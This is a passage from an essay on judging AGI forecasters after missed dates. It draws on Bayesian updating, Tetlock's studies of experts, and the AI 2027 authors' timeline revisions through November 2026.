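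The same effect appears in equipment failures. According to *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007), the statistician Frank Proschan studied the intervals between failures on a group of planes and found that the failure rate in the pooled data seemed to fall with time. He explained that each plane had its own constant rate. The long intervals came mostly from the reliable planes, so the longer an interval had already lasted, the more likely it was to belong to one of them. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) gives the general result for two rates: the combined rate falls over time and approaches the slower one. For the unsure forecaster, the chance of AGI in the coming year falls from 11.5% at the start to 6.4% after six years without it.

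A short gap that stays the same for many years is therefore odder than one that grows. Suppose a forecaster starts out 90% confident in the three-year rate, with the other 10% on the thirty-year rate, and still says "three years" after fifteen years without AGI. The passage of time alone should have lowered her confidence in the three-year rate to about 28%. She can justify the unchanged gap only if news of progress made up the difference, and she should be able to say what that news was.

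A forecaster's full distribution shows how far her median should move if that date passes without the event. If she has learned nothing else, her new median is the old 75th percentile, the date by which she had given the event a 75% chance. Lifland's 75th percentile lay between mid-2032 and 2085, so if his median date passed without an Automated Coder, his next median could be many years later. His distribution has five years between the 10% date and the 50% date and more than fifty between the 50% date and the 90% date. In a reply to a reader, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that more data should narrow the uncertainty on average, but that if AGI starts to look further off, the uncertainty may grow because the probability "gets smeared out over more years".

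All of this assumes the forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't come. Real forecasters also see how good the latest systems are, which can lead them to move their dates earlier, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did during 2026.

### The late bus

A year that passes without the predicted event can make the event more likely the next year, but not if the yearly chance is constant. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. Buses run every half hour, but only 60% of the city's routes are still running. If hers is, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight.

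With *n* intervals, a starting probability *L* and *i* intervals already gone, the chance that the bus will come at all is

(n − i)L / (n − iL),

and the chance that it will come in the next interval is

L / (n − iL).

If no bus comes, the chance that one will still come falls from 60% to 56% by 11:35, 43% by 11:45 and 20% by 11:55. Over the same period, the chance of a bus in the next five minutes rises from 10% to 11%, then 14%, then 20%. As she waits, she should become less hopeful of getting home by bus but watch the road more closely.

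Some people expect, roughly, that present methods will either produce AGI within a few years, while money and chips last, or stall and leave a long wait. Each year without AGI should make such a person less confident that it will come in that window at all, but she may think the coming year likelier than she thought the last one was. "It didn't happen this year, so next year is more likely" sounds like doubling down, but it is correct reasoning if her total probability for the window has fallen.

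Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the bus problem and a similar one about a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. Only 12 saw that the overall chance should fall with each failure while the immediate chance rises, and nobody who gave numbers got them right. In 43 of the 122 answers, the student assumed that the starting probability never changes, however many drawers turn out to be empty. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one wrote. These students had no leader, no community and nothing to lose by changing the figure, so a forecaster who fails to lower her probability after an empty year may just be bad at this kind of calculation, like most people. But the students were only answering on paper, and a commenter on *Hope Function*, a LessWrong post about the chapter, doubted that those who called it fifty-fifty would really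 bet on a bus at 11:59.

### Seventy years without AGI

The post's writer thought the same mathematics "defuse[s] a common scoffing criticism" of old technology forecasts, and suggested applying it to somebody who checks every year whether AI has arrived. An editor's note in the online copy of the chapter by Falk and colleagues quotes a 2012 attempt at this by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They imagined a coin tossed every year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, with AI arriving the first time it lands heads. If AI had a 10% chance each year, 56 years without it would have had a probability of only 0.3%. If the chance was 1% a year, or one in a million, a wait that long is unsurprising. The wait is therefore strong evidence against the 1956 view that AI was easy, but almost no evidence about whether it will take another two hundred years or two million.

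Tom Davidson developed this into a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, the formula behind the 1-in-202 chance for a list of 200 failed doomsdays. Applied to AGI, the rule implies that the scientists at Dartmouth should have expected to succeed within a year with a probability of 50%, which is absurd. He replaced that 50% with a chosen first-year chance *f*, and added a number *v* for how firmly the forecaster holds it. After *n* failed years, the chance of AGI in the next year is

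v / (v/f + n).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a short guide to the report, gives an example in which *f* is 1 in 100. If *v* is 1, a hundred failed years halve the chance to 1 in 200. If *v* is 10, they reduce it only to 1 in 110.

Davidson's middle choice for *f*, counting in calendar years, was 1 in 300, with *v* at 1. After the seventy years to 2026, his formula gives 1 in 370, which is only slightly lower. After *n* years without AGI, the median is 1/*f* + *n* − 1 years away, so each further year without it makes the remaining wait a year longer and the median date two years later. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. On this model, anyone who gave AGI by 2036 less than about a 5% chance would have had to think in 1956 that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

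Davidson's model leaves out how capable AI systems have become because he wanted only a starting point. When he counted researchers and computing power as well as years, his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. So the long wait since 1956 is a poor argument for either side of the dispute about the next few years.

### Which movements are suspect

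If median dates can slip honestly, a critic needs something else to check. The better place to look is the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2045", because the forecaster can't excuse a change there by moving the date. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

P(now) = E[P(later)].

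A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year, on average, already has reason to be more confident today. Her confidence should be a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value.

The forecaster with the two rates satisfies the rule. At the start she gives AGI within twenty years a 68% chance. She also gives a 44% chance that it arrives in the first six years, which would raise her probability to 100%. If it doesn't arrive by then, which has a 56% chance, her formula gives 43% for the fourteen years left. The average is 0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 43%, or 68% again. She can see in advance that her figure will probably fall by 25 points, which is fine because the smaller chance of a 32-point rise balances it.

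The rule allows a rational forecaster to predict the direction of her next change, but people often state it too strongly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of whether AI agents revise their beliefs sensibly, has the correct formula but explains it in words as meaning that a rational agent can't predict that direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky once made fun of people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis (2023) replies in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that predictable directions are normal. In early 2022, for example, Emmanuel Macron was about a 60% favourite to win re-election as president of France, and a forecaster who believed that should have expected the next piece of news to favour him too. If good news would raise her forecast to 63%, bad news would lower it to 54%, and good news is twice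 as likely, her expected change is zero, yet she would usually move up without making any error.

Lewis thinks the downward drift is especially common for questions of the form "will this happen by a certain date?", because the time left keeps shrinking. AGI forecasts have this form, and outsiders can only observe them while AGI hasn't arrived. During that time, honest forecasters' probabilities tend to fall and their median dates tend to get later. Evasive forecasters can show the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't distinguish them from honest ones.

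A critic should be suspicious of a probability that stays the same when it should have fallen. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, with the same chance each year if it hasn't arrived already. At the start of 2029, with no AGI and no other news, she should give the remaining two years about 24%. If she still says 50%, she should explain why. She could answer that she always expected the chance to be concentrated in 2029 and 2030, but that only helps if she said so in 2026.

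In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, wrote in the AI Futures Project post that private information pushed him towards shorter timelines. He said he would revisit his views in one to three months and expected to update towards "somewhat shorter timelines", but he left his median unchanged. If he meant that on average he expected to give AGI by some fixed year a higher probability, the rule required him to raise it at once. If he meant only that a small move earlier was more likely than a larger move later, he followed the rule. His wording fits either reading, and he may not have finished thinking about the information.

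Crowd forecasts can break the rule that changes in a forecast should be unpredictable, because some forecasters are slow to update. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes an imaginary case at the start of a war, in which many people put the chance of occupation at 80% before events show that the real figure is nearer 10%. If only a couple of new people forecast the new figure each day, the average falls predictably for weeks. It also describes Metaculus's actual weighting as better than this simple average, but not good enough to remove the problem. A slowly moving Metaculus date for AGI may therefore show that some people haven't updated their forecasts recently.

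Forecasters can also change their probabilities too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) contains a second rule, which follows from the first. On average, the sum of the squared changes in a probability P must equal the reduction in uncertainty, where uncertainty is P(1 − P). A forecaster who regularly swings between 30% and 60% with every new model release, and ends up no nearer to 0% or 100%, is overreacting. Both rules concern averages, so a critic needs many series of forecasts to apply them.

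### One miss and a forecaster's record

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome can't measure it. If she gave an event a 30% chance and it happened, 30% may still have been the right probability.

Even twenty forecasts are weak evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A well calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent forecasts at 50% will have between six and fourteen come true about 96% of the time. A forecaster whose "50%" events happen 65% of the time will land in the same range about 75% of the time. There are fewer AGI forecasts than that, and they are not independent. If AI progress stalls, the dates for the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and every later milestone will all be missed.

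A short record can also make the worse forecaster look better. In an example from Lewis, a well calibrated crowd gives ten events a 90% chance each, and a bolder forecaster gives each of them 99%. Nine happen. She was closer than the crowd on those nine, so a spectator would probably admire her. But on the Brier score, a standard measure in which lower is better, she gets 0.196 and the crowd gets 0.180, because the one failure adds so much to her score. Similarly, a sceptic who says every year that AGI will certainly not come within the year has a perfect score until the year it comes.

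People whose predictions fail naturally insist that they still judged the evidence correctly, a defence the philosopher Aaron Bronfman describes in *Rationality in Hindsight*. They may be right, but an outsider can assess the claim only if the forecasters wrote down their reasons beforehand, since anyone can put together a sensible case for a bad forecast afterwards.

### What makes a miss clear

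A forecast first needs a fixed definition of the event, because the wording of an AGI question can move the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the AI Futures Project post, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, and 2116 for machines able to do every human job. A forecaster who specified neither definition could claim success when one was met and deny failure when the other was not. The Automated Coder is a better target, although outsiders would still have to judge whether a company could do without its human programmers.

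The forecaster also has to give a probability and a date. "AGI could arrive by 2027" can't turn out wrong, because it doesn't say how likely that is, and "AGI is very likely soon" has no deadline to miss. If the forecast is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, a reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a miss should count against the forecaster.

A forecast that meets all these requirements may still take years to test. A reader of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post complained about this, asking whether the new model could be tested before an Automated Coder appeared or 2031 ended. He wanted smaller milestones, with named forecasters and a record of what each had said.

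Interim predictions of this kind can be stronger evidence than the passing of the final date. Suppose holders of the short view give a 70% chance that AI companies' revenue will quadruple in a year, and holders of the long view give it 20%. A reader who starts with 50% confidence in the short view should raise that to 78% if revenue quadruples and lower it to 27% if it doesn't. That drop is larger than the one she should make if the 50% date passed without AGI. The two sides have to disagree about the prediction, because a result they both thought equally likely would not change her confidence.

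Kokotajlo made something close to such a prediction in the same post. He said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones. He gave no probabilities, so a reader can check the direction of his next revision but not its size. He also planned to watch METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. But the tests become more expensive as the tasks get longer, and he feared that METR would "have basically given up" on measuring them by 2027.

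## Revision, excuse and doubling down: how to tell them apart

Bayes' rule sets how far a forecaster should change her mind after a miss, and few people go that far. The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from political experts and asked them to explain the ones that failed. These experts resemble AGI forecasters more closely than Jensen's followers do, because they made secular predictions with probabilities attached and didn't have to dig shelters to prepare for them.

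### Political experts after a miss

In the early 1980s American liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was driving Soviet leaders back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and brought in reforms that neither side had foreseen. Tetlock recalls in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that nearly everybody still felt vindicated. Conservatives said that American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said that the Soviet economy had been failing anyway. In a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock described this with an old phrase, "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", which means that people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

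Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 82,361 predictions by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience. They might, for example, divide the probability among three outcomes for a government: losing its position, keeping it or strengthening it. They did barely better than giving each outcome a one-third chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past.

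The experts Tetlock questioned were also far too confident. In 1988, he asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. Overall, according to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, experts who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time.

To measure how much experts learned from a miss, Tetlock asked some of them to make what he called reputational bets. Before the event, each expert said how likely her own view of the situation was to be correct, how likely the outcome was if it was correct, and how likely the outcome was if the main rival view was correct instead. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence she should have afterwards. Suppose she was 80% confident in her view, which gave the Soviet Union a 90% chance of surviving until 1993, while the rival view gave it 40%. After the collapse her confidence should be

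(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%,

a drop of 40 points.

How far experts moved depended on how they thought. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who explain everything by one big idea, and foxes, who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting ones. Collins reports that after a surprise, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. In the invented example, a typical fox would end at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way and became more confident, which is doubling down in the strict sense.

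These figures provide the comparison group that premise 4 needs. An AGI forecaster who lowers her confidence by half as much as Bayes' rule requires is behaving like an ordinary expert, and a critic who calls her a cultist for it would have to say the same of most of Tetlock's sample. The comparison is imperfect, because Tetlock's experts had little at stake in filling in a survey, whereas an AGI forecaster has often published her date under her own name. The best-known experts may also be worse than average. The media prefer decisive hedgehogs to cautious foxes, according to a summary of the book by the investment-research firm CXO Advisory.

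### The defences

In two papers from 1998 and 1999, and again in the book, Tetlock catalogued the arguments experts used to defend failed forecasts. The table gives the five most relevant here, with examples from the politics of those years.

| Defence | Illustration | When it is a fair point |
|---|---|---|
| Right but early | Canada has not broken up yet, but the separatist pressure is still there | The forecaster gives a new date and expects visible steps towards it |
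| It nearly happened | The 1991 coup against Gorbachev could have saved Soviet communism | The near miss was likelier on her view than on her rivals' |
| An outside shock intervened | Israelis and Palestinians would have made peace if an assassin had not killed Yitzhak Rabin | The shock was large, and her theory never claimed to cover such things |
| The conditions were not met | Rapid market reform would have worked in Russia, but nobody properly tried it | She stated the condition beforehand, and outsiders can see that it failed |
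| It was the right mistake | Overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it | She was giving a warning, and said so, when others took it for a best guess |

Some experts retreated further and said that nobody can predict politics, although they had been willing to give high probabilities earlier.

Any of these defences can be correct. In 1995 Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, so an expert who had expected separation could fairly say that the result counted much less against his theory than a landslide would have. But experts used the defences selectively. Those whose predictions had failed said that the result was a near miss, while hardly any of those whose predictions had come true admitted that they had nearly been wrong. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock also presented experts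 with imaginary discoveries in historical archives, and they found more fault with the research when it went against their theory.

Tetlock took the excuses seriously. When hedgehogs said they had made the right mistake, he adjusted the scoring to allow for it, and they still did worse than foxes. Others said the questions covered too short a period and long-term trends would prove them right. But hedgehogs belonged to opposing political camps, so at most a few of them could be right.

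### Whether correction backfires

The strongest version of premise 4 is that contrary evidence makes believers more certain, which psychologists call the backfire effect. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students a news story in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq might have passed weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Some copies included the correction that an official American report had found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons until just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. But the study included only a few dozen conservatives.

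Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reliably produce the effect (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2019). A 2020 review by Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues found widespread failures to replicate it, even under favourable conditions. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that other causes probably explain why political misperceptions last.

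Before that, he and Reifler had joined Wood and Porter in testing fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made even Trump's supporters more accurate about the facts, but did not measurably change what they thought of him. Something similar could happen after a missed AGI date. A forecaster might readily concede the date and remain just as confident in the reasoning that produced it, as Martin kept trusting her messages after the flood failed to come. (The people in these experiments were judging a politician's claims, though, and it may be harder to accept a correction to one's own.)

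Becoming more confident after meeting an opposing argument may be rational. Gwern, in *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, treats each argument as a data point that somebody may have selected. If a determined critic of AGI forecasts searches for the best case against them and finds only a weak one, there was probably nothing better to find, so a forecaster may reasonably feel surer after reading it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a year in which AGI fails to arrive, because no critic selected that evidence.

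### Four responses to a miss

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and an 85% chance by the end of 2040. AGI doesn't arrive by 2030. If she has learned nothing else, she should now give it by 2040

(85 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 62.5%.

An outsider can distinguish four things she might do.

| Response | What an outsider would see | What she might say in 2031 |
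|---|---|---|
| Revision | She states the old and new figures, and the change goes the way the evidence points | "I gave AGI by 2040 85%, and now I give it about 60%." |
| Reinterpretation | She says the event happened, in a sense she had not stated before | "We did get AGI in 2029, but companies were slow to use it." |
| Excuse | She admits that the event did not happen and gives a reason why the miss should count for little | "An export ban kept chips from the companies, so 2030 tells you nothing." |
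| Doubling down | Her confidence is as high as before or higher, or she campaigns harder, with no new evidence to justify it | "AGI by 2040 is still at least 85% likely." |

These can overlap, because an excuse concerns how she explains the miss and doubling down concerns whether she changes her belief. If the export ban was real and she lowers her figure to 75%, she has revised, and the ban may be a good reason not to lower it further. If there was no ban and she still says 85%, she has doubled down and made an excuse.

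People who refuse to change their minds in an argument aren't necessarily doubling down. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters nearly ruled out AI winning the mathematics gold medal. Participants also spent four months trading arguments about threats to humanity, with rewards for good ones, and neither specialists nor superforecasters changed the other side's views much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group about 0.12%. At least one group is badly wrong, but no event has yet shown which.

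### A checklist

Six questions help to sort the responses, and they apply equally to someone who predicted that AGI was far away.

1. Did she restate the old forecast accurately, with its event, date and probability? Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had given. A forecaster may recall her 60% as "a real possibility". Critics can fail this test too, for example by treating the most likely year in *AI 2027* as a promise.
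2. Did her probability of a fixed event move? A later median date doesn't settle this, since an honest forecaster's median slips too.
3. How far should it have moved? Her earlier figures give a rough answer, as with the fall from 85% to 62.5%. Without such figures, an outsider can judge only the direction. She should also have said what she would expect to see if her view were wrong, which few of Tetlock's experts considered without prompting.
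4. Did she change the definition? She may have good reasons to choose a better milestone, but she should score the old forecast on the old definition before doing so.
5. Can outsiders check her explanation? "Companies bought half the chips I assumed" is a claim about sales figures. "The world wasn't ready" could follow any miss at all.
6. Does she revise in both directions? Someone who moves her date earlier whenever a model does well should move it later when one disappoints.

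Some of the six matter more than others. A vague explanation is a minor fault if the forecaster has lowered her probability by the right amount, because her forecast already accounts for the error. Changing the definition is more serious, because it can remove the miss from the record and leave no error to measure.

A forecaster who passes may still be inaccurate. In the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that Tetlock's team joined from 2011, people who revised often and in small steps tended to be more accurate, but people can also revise for bad reasons. Tetlock once asked experts to divide the question of whether Canada would break up into detailed scenarios, with separate probabilities for combinations of election results, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 for the foxes, because open-minded people found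 each new story plausible. When the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A forecaster who moves her date after writing a vivid scenario, with no new observation, may be making the same mistake.

### When "right but early" is partly true

Suppose a forecaster predicts at the start of 2027 that by the end of 2029 AI systems will complete, without help, software projects that take a skilled person a month. A sceptic disagrees. By then, the systems can complete only projects that take a skilled person a few days. The forecaster says she was right but early, and the sceptic says she was wrong.

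Their stated probabilities would settle most of this.

| Longest projects AI completes by the end of 2029 | Forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A month or more | 60% | 10% |
| A few days | 25% | 20% |
| A day or less | 15% | 70% |

Suppose a reader trusted the two equally. If she recorded only that the headline prediction failed, she would compare the 40% chance the forecaster gave to that failure with the sceptic's 90%, and her confidence in the forecaster would fall from 50% to 31%. If she used the whole table, she would compare 25% with 20%, and her confidence would rise to 56%, because the forecaster gave what happened a slightly higher probability than the sceptic did. This defence works only because the forecaster published the middle row in advance.

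She still has to change her date. Say she forecast at the end of 2026 that the systems would manage projects of a few days by the middle of 2028 and month-long projects eighteen months after that. The first step took three years instead of eighteen months. If progress is running at half the speed she expected, the second step should also take three years, which makes the new date the end of 2032. If she adds only the eighteen lost months, she gets the middle of 2031 and has admitted the delay without correcting her estimate of the pace. If she says she was "right but early" and gives no new date, she is only making an excuse.

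### A forecast that moves later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project's dates moved later after *AI 2027* came out and earlier again during 2026. A critic could say that its forecasters were drifting with the news, or that they conceded for a while and then returned to the date they preferred. Bayes' rule allows such changes, since the evidence can favour later dates one year and earlier dates the next. But question 6 alone cannot rule out bias, because forecasters may revise in both directions and still give unwelcome news less weight.

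Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by some year. She gets bad news that is twice as likely if AGI won't arrive by then, followed by good news that is twice as likely if it will. The two cancel, so she should fall to 25% and return to 40%. If she instead underweights the bad news, multiplying her odds by about 0.71 rather than 0.5, she falls only to 32%, and the good news then lifts her to 49%. After three rounds of news that cancels out, she is at 65%. She has moved down as often as up and can describe every change as a response to evidence. Tetlock's hedgehogs, who moved only a fifth as far as they should have after a surprise, would drift even faster if they updated fully on welcome news.

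To tell whether a forecaster is revising her date evenhandedly, a critic has to compare how much similar pieces of evidence moved it. If a disappointing model release delayed her date by six months, an equally impressive one should bring it forward by a similar amount. If she dismissed slow progress on a test as a flaw in the test, she shouldn't cite fast progress on the same test as evidence a year later.

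Returning to the original date doesn't make the original forecast right. If a forecaster returns to it because of things she hadn't foreseen, she has made a new forecast for the same year. If she says she was right all along, she fails the first question on the checklist, because for part of that time she gave a different date.

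## How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

Since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its forecasters have moved their published dates much later once and earlier three times. The dates are easy to misread because the forecasters also changed their headline milestone twice.

In April 2025 the milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI system as productive as a company's programming staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. In December 2025 the forecasters switched to the Automated Coder, which only has to replace the programmers a company already has. In November 2026 they focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which must also match the best human researchers at "research taste", their term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

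They also forecast a harder milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In their charts of past forecasts, "AGI" means TED-AI.

| Date | Milestone | Old median | New median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | None | Lifland: 2030 | Their model gave December 2028, and he allowed for unknown errors |
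| 31 December 2025 | Superhuman coder (model output, not a personal forecast) | January 2027 or September 2028 | December 2031 | Mistakes and gaps in the old model |
| 31 December 2025 | Automated Coder | None | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: mid-2032 | The new model, with Lifland's allowance for errors |
| 27 January 2026 | Clarification of earlier forecasts | — | — | Readers had misunderstood the changes |
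| 12 February 2026 | Grading of the scenario | — | — | Events were moving at about 65% of its pace |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: early 2032 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 | Kokotajlo: November 2027. Lifland: January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed and on revenue |
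| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: end of 2028. Lifland: about 2030 | Both: 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

### The year in the title

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their "best guess" and one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added the note that Pinker quotes, about their most likely year and their later medians, "to prevent misunderstandings".

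Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than the year in the title. The model's date was December 2028, but he chose a later one because he expected, correctly, that the model contained mistakes nobody had found yet.

Critics who say the forecasters predicted AGI in 2027 are therefore not quite right. But the forecasters put the year in the title, which invited readers to mistake it for their forecast.

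### A model with mistakes in it

The model that the AI Futures Project published on 31 December 2025 starts from METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons and guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then adjust for slower growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI in AI research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last.

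With Lifland's settings at their middle values, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got faster, or September 2028 if they didn't. The new one gave December 2031. The forecasters accounted for the gap of nearly five years as follows:

- about two years because AI systems short of a superhuman coder would speed up research less than they had assumed
- about one year from new estimates of the time-horizon trend and similar settings
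- about one year from slower growth in computing power and staff
- about one year because experiments need computing power as well as people, which the old model had ignored.

Part of the two-year item came from errors in the old model. It assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and the forecasters wrote that they hadn't noticed this assumption. It also had a bug in how it filled in the speed-up between present systems and the superhuman coder.

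The AI 2027 forecasters said that corrections to their own work had changed their views more than new evidence had. None of their forecast dates had passed, so their biggest move to later dates was not a response to a missed one. The move is still useful evidence about the forecasters, because they found faults in their best-known work and published a result that made its title look wrong.

Kokotajlo had a strong feeling that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he conceded that his intuitions were probably at fault and mostly went with the model. He still expected the events of *AI 2027* in roughly the same order, perhaps a year or two later. He also thought it more likely than not that progress on tests would slow within a year or two, because he doubted that companies could keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards for successful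 attempts, as fast as they had since 2024. Over the following year, progress sped up.

### A clarification and a grade

The "three to five years later" figure compared two models, though it can be misread as the change in the forecasters' own views. Lifland's own forecast moved less because he had already discounted the old model. His dates of 2030 and mid-2032 don't give the exact change, because the second is for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone. On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post on how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings", and linked to it from the top of the December post.

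On 12 February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after its publication would instead happen a little over three years after, in spring 2028.

The 65% combines very different measures. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that by the forecasters' own estimate, the speedup AI gives programmers had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. Revenue was at 80%. The 65% mostly reflected test scores and data centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction.

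Both points are fair, but the 17% matters more because the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. Buildings and money could be on schedule while the research speedup that was supposed to drive everything else is far behind.

### Earlier in April, and again in August

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues published an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

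Three of the forecasters' four reasons came from measurement. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon tests, newer models had done well on them, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to four and a half.

The fourth was a judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. He cut that to one year because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings his date forward by about six months. His judgement may be right, but outsiders can't check it as they can check a doubling time.

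The forecasters also mentioned that some researchers at AI companies were "doubling down" on their early dates. They counted this as slight evidence for early dates, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. This is a reasonable use of testimony, but the evidence is weak because people inside a company might say the same thing whatever the evidence showed.

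By August the forecasters had found two more ways to date the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described one based on AI companies' revenue and one, which they preferred, based on coding uplift. If *u* is how many times faster programmers work with AI, they assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling every five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The number of doublings is then

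log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25,

which takes about 21 months and ends in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the first number. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, from a METR study. METR thought the study's results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. A survey of Anthropic's staff had given 4, which would mean September 2027. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between the METR estimate, which was probably too low, and the staff estimate, which was probably too high.

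The forecasters wrote that their dates had moved "slightly" earlier. Kokotajlo's overall median, which blended all three methods, was now November 2027, and the third author, Brendan Halstead, gave January 2029. Kokotajlo had a 2027 date again three months before METR's report appeared, but it was for the Automated Coder, not the Superhuman AI Researcher.

They also graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. In the same post, they changed the model to account for the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder.

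### What METR reported in November

METR's researchers studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Their main evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it rose afterward.

It had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data included unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

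Lifland and colleagues turned this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. The simplest way to get that figure is to add 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to the normal pace of 1. In the scenario, progress reaches that speed about five months later, in the spring of 2027.

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It also warned that the tests may exaggerate progress on ordinary work, because they use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae also reports that METR treated staff polls as very weak evidence. In informal Slack votes, employees had estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but they gave little thought to their answers, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

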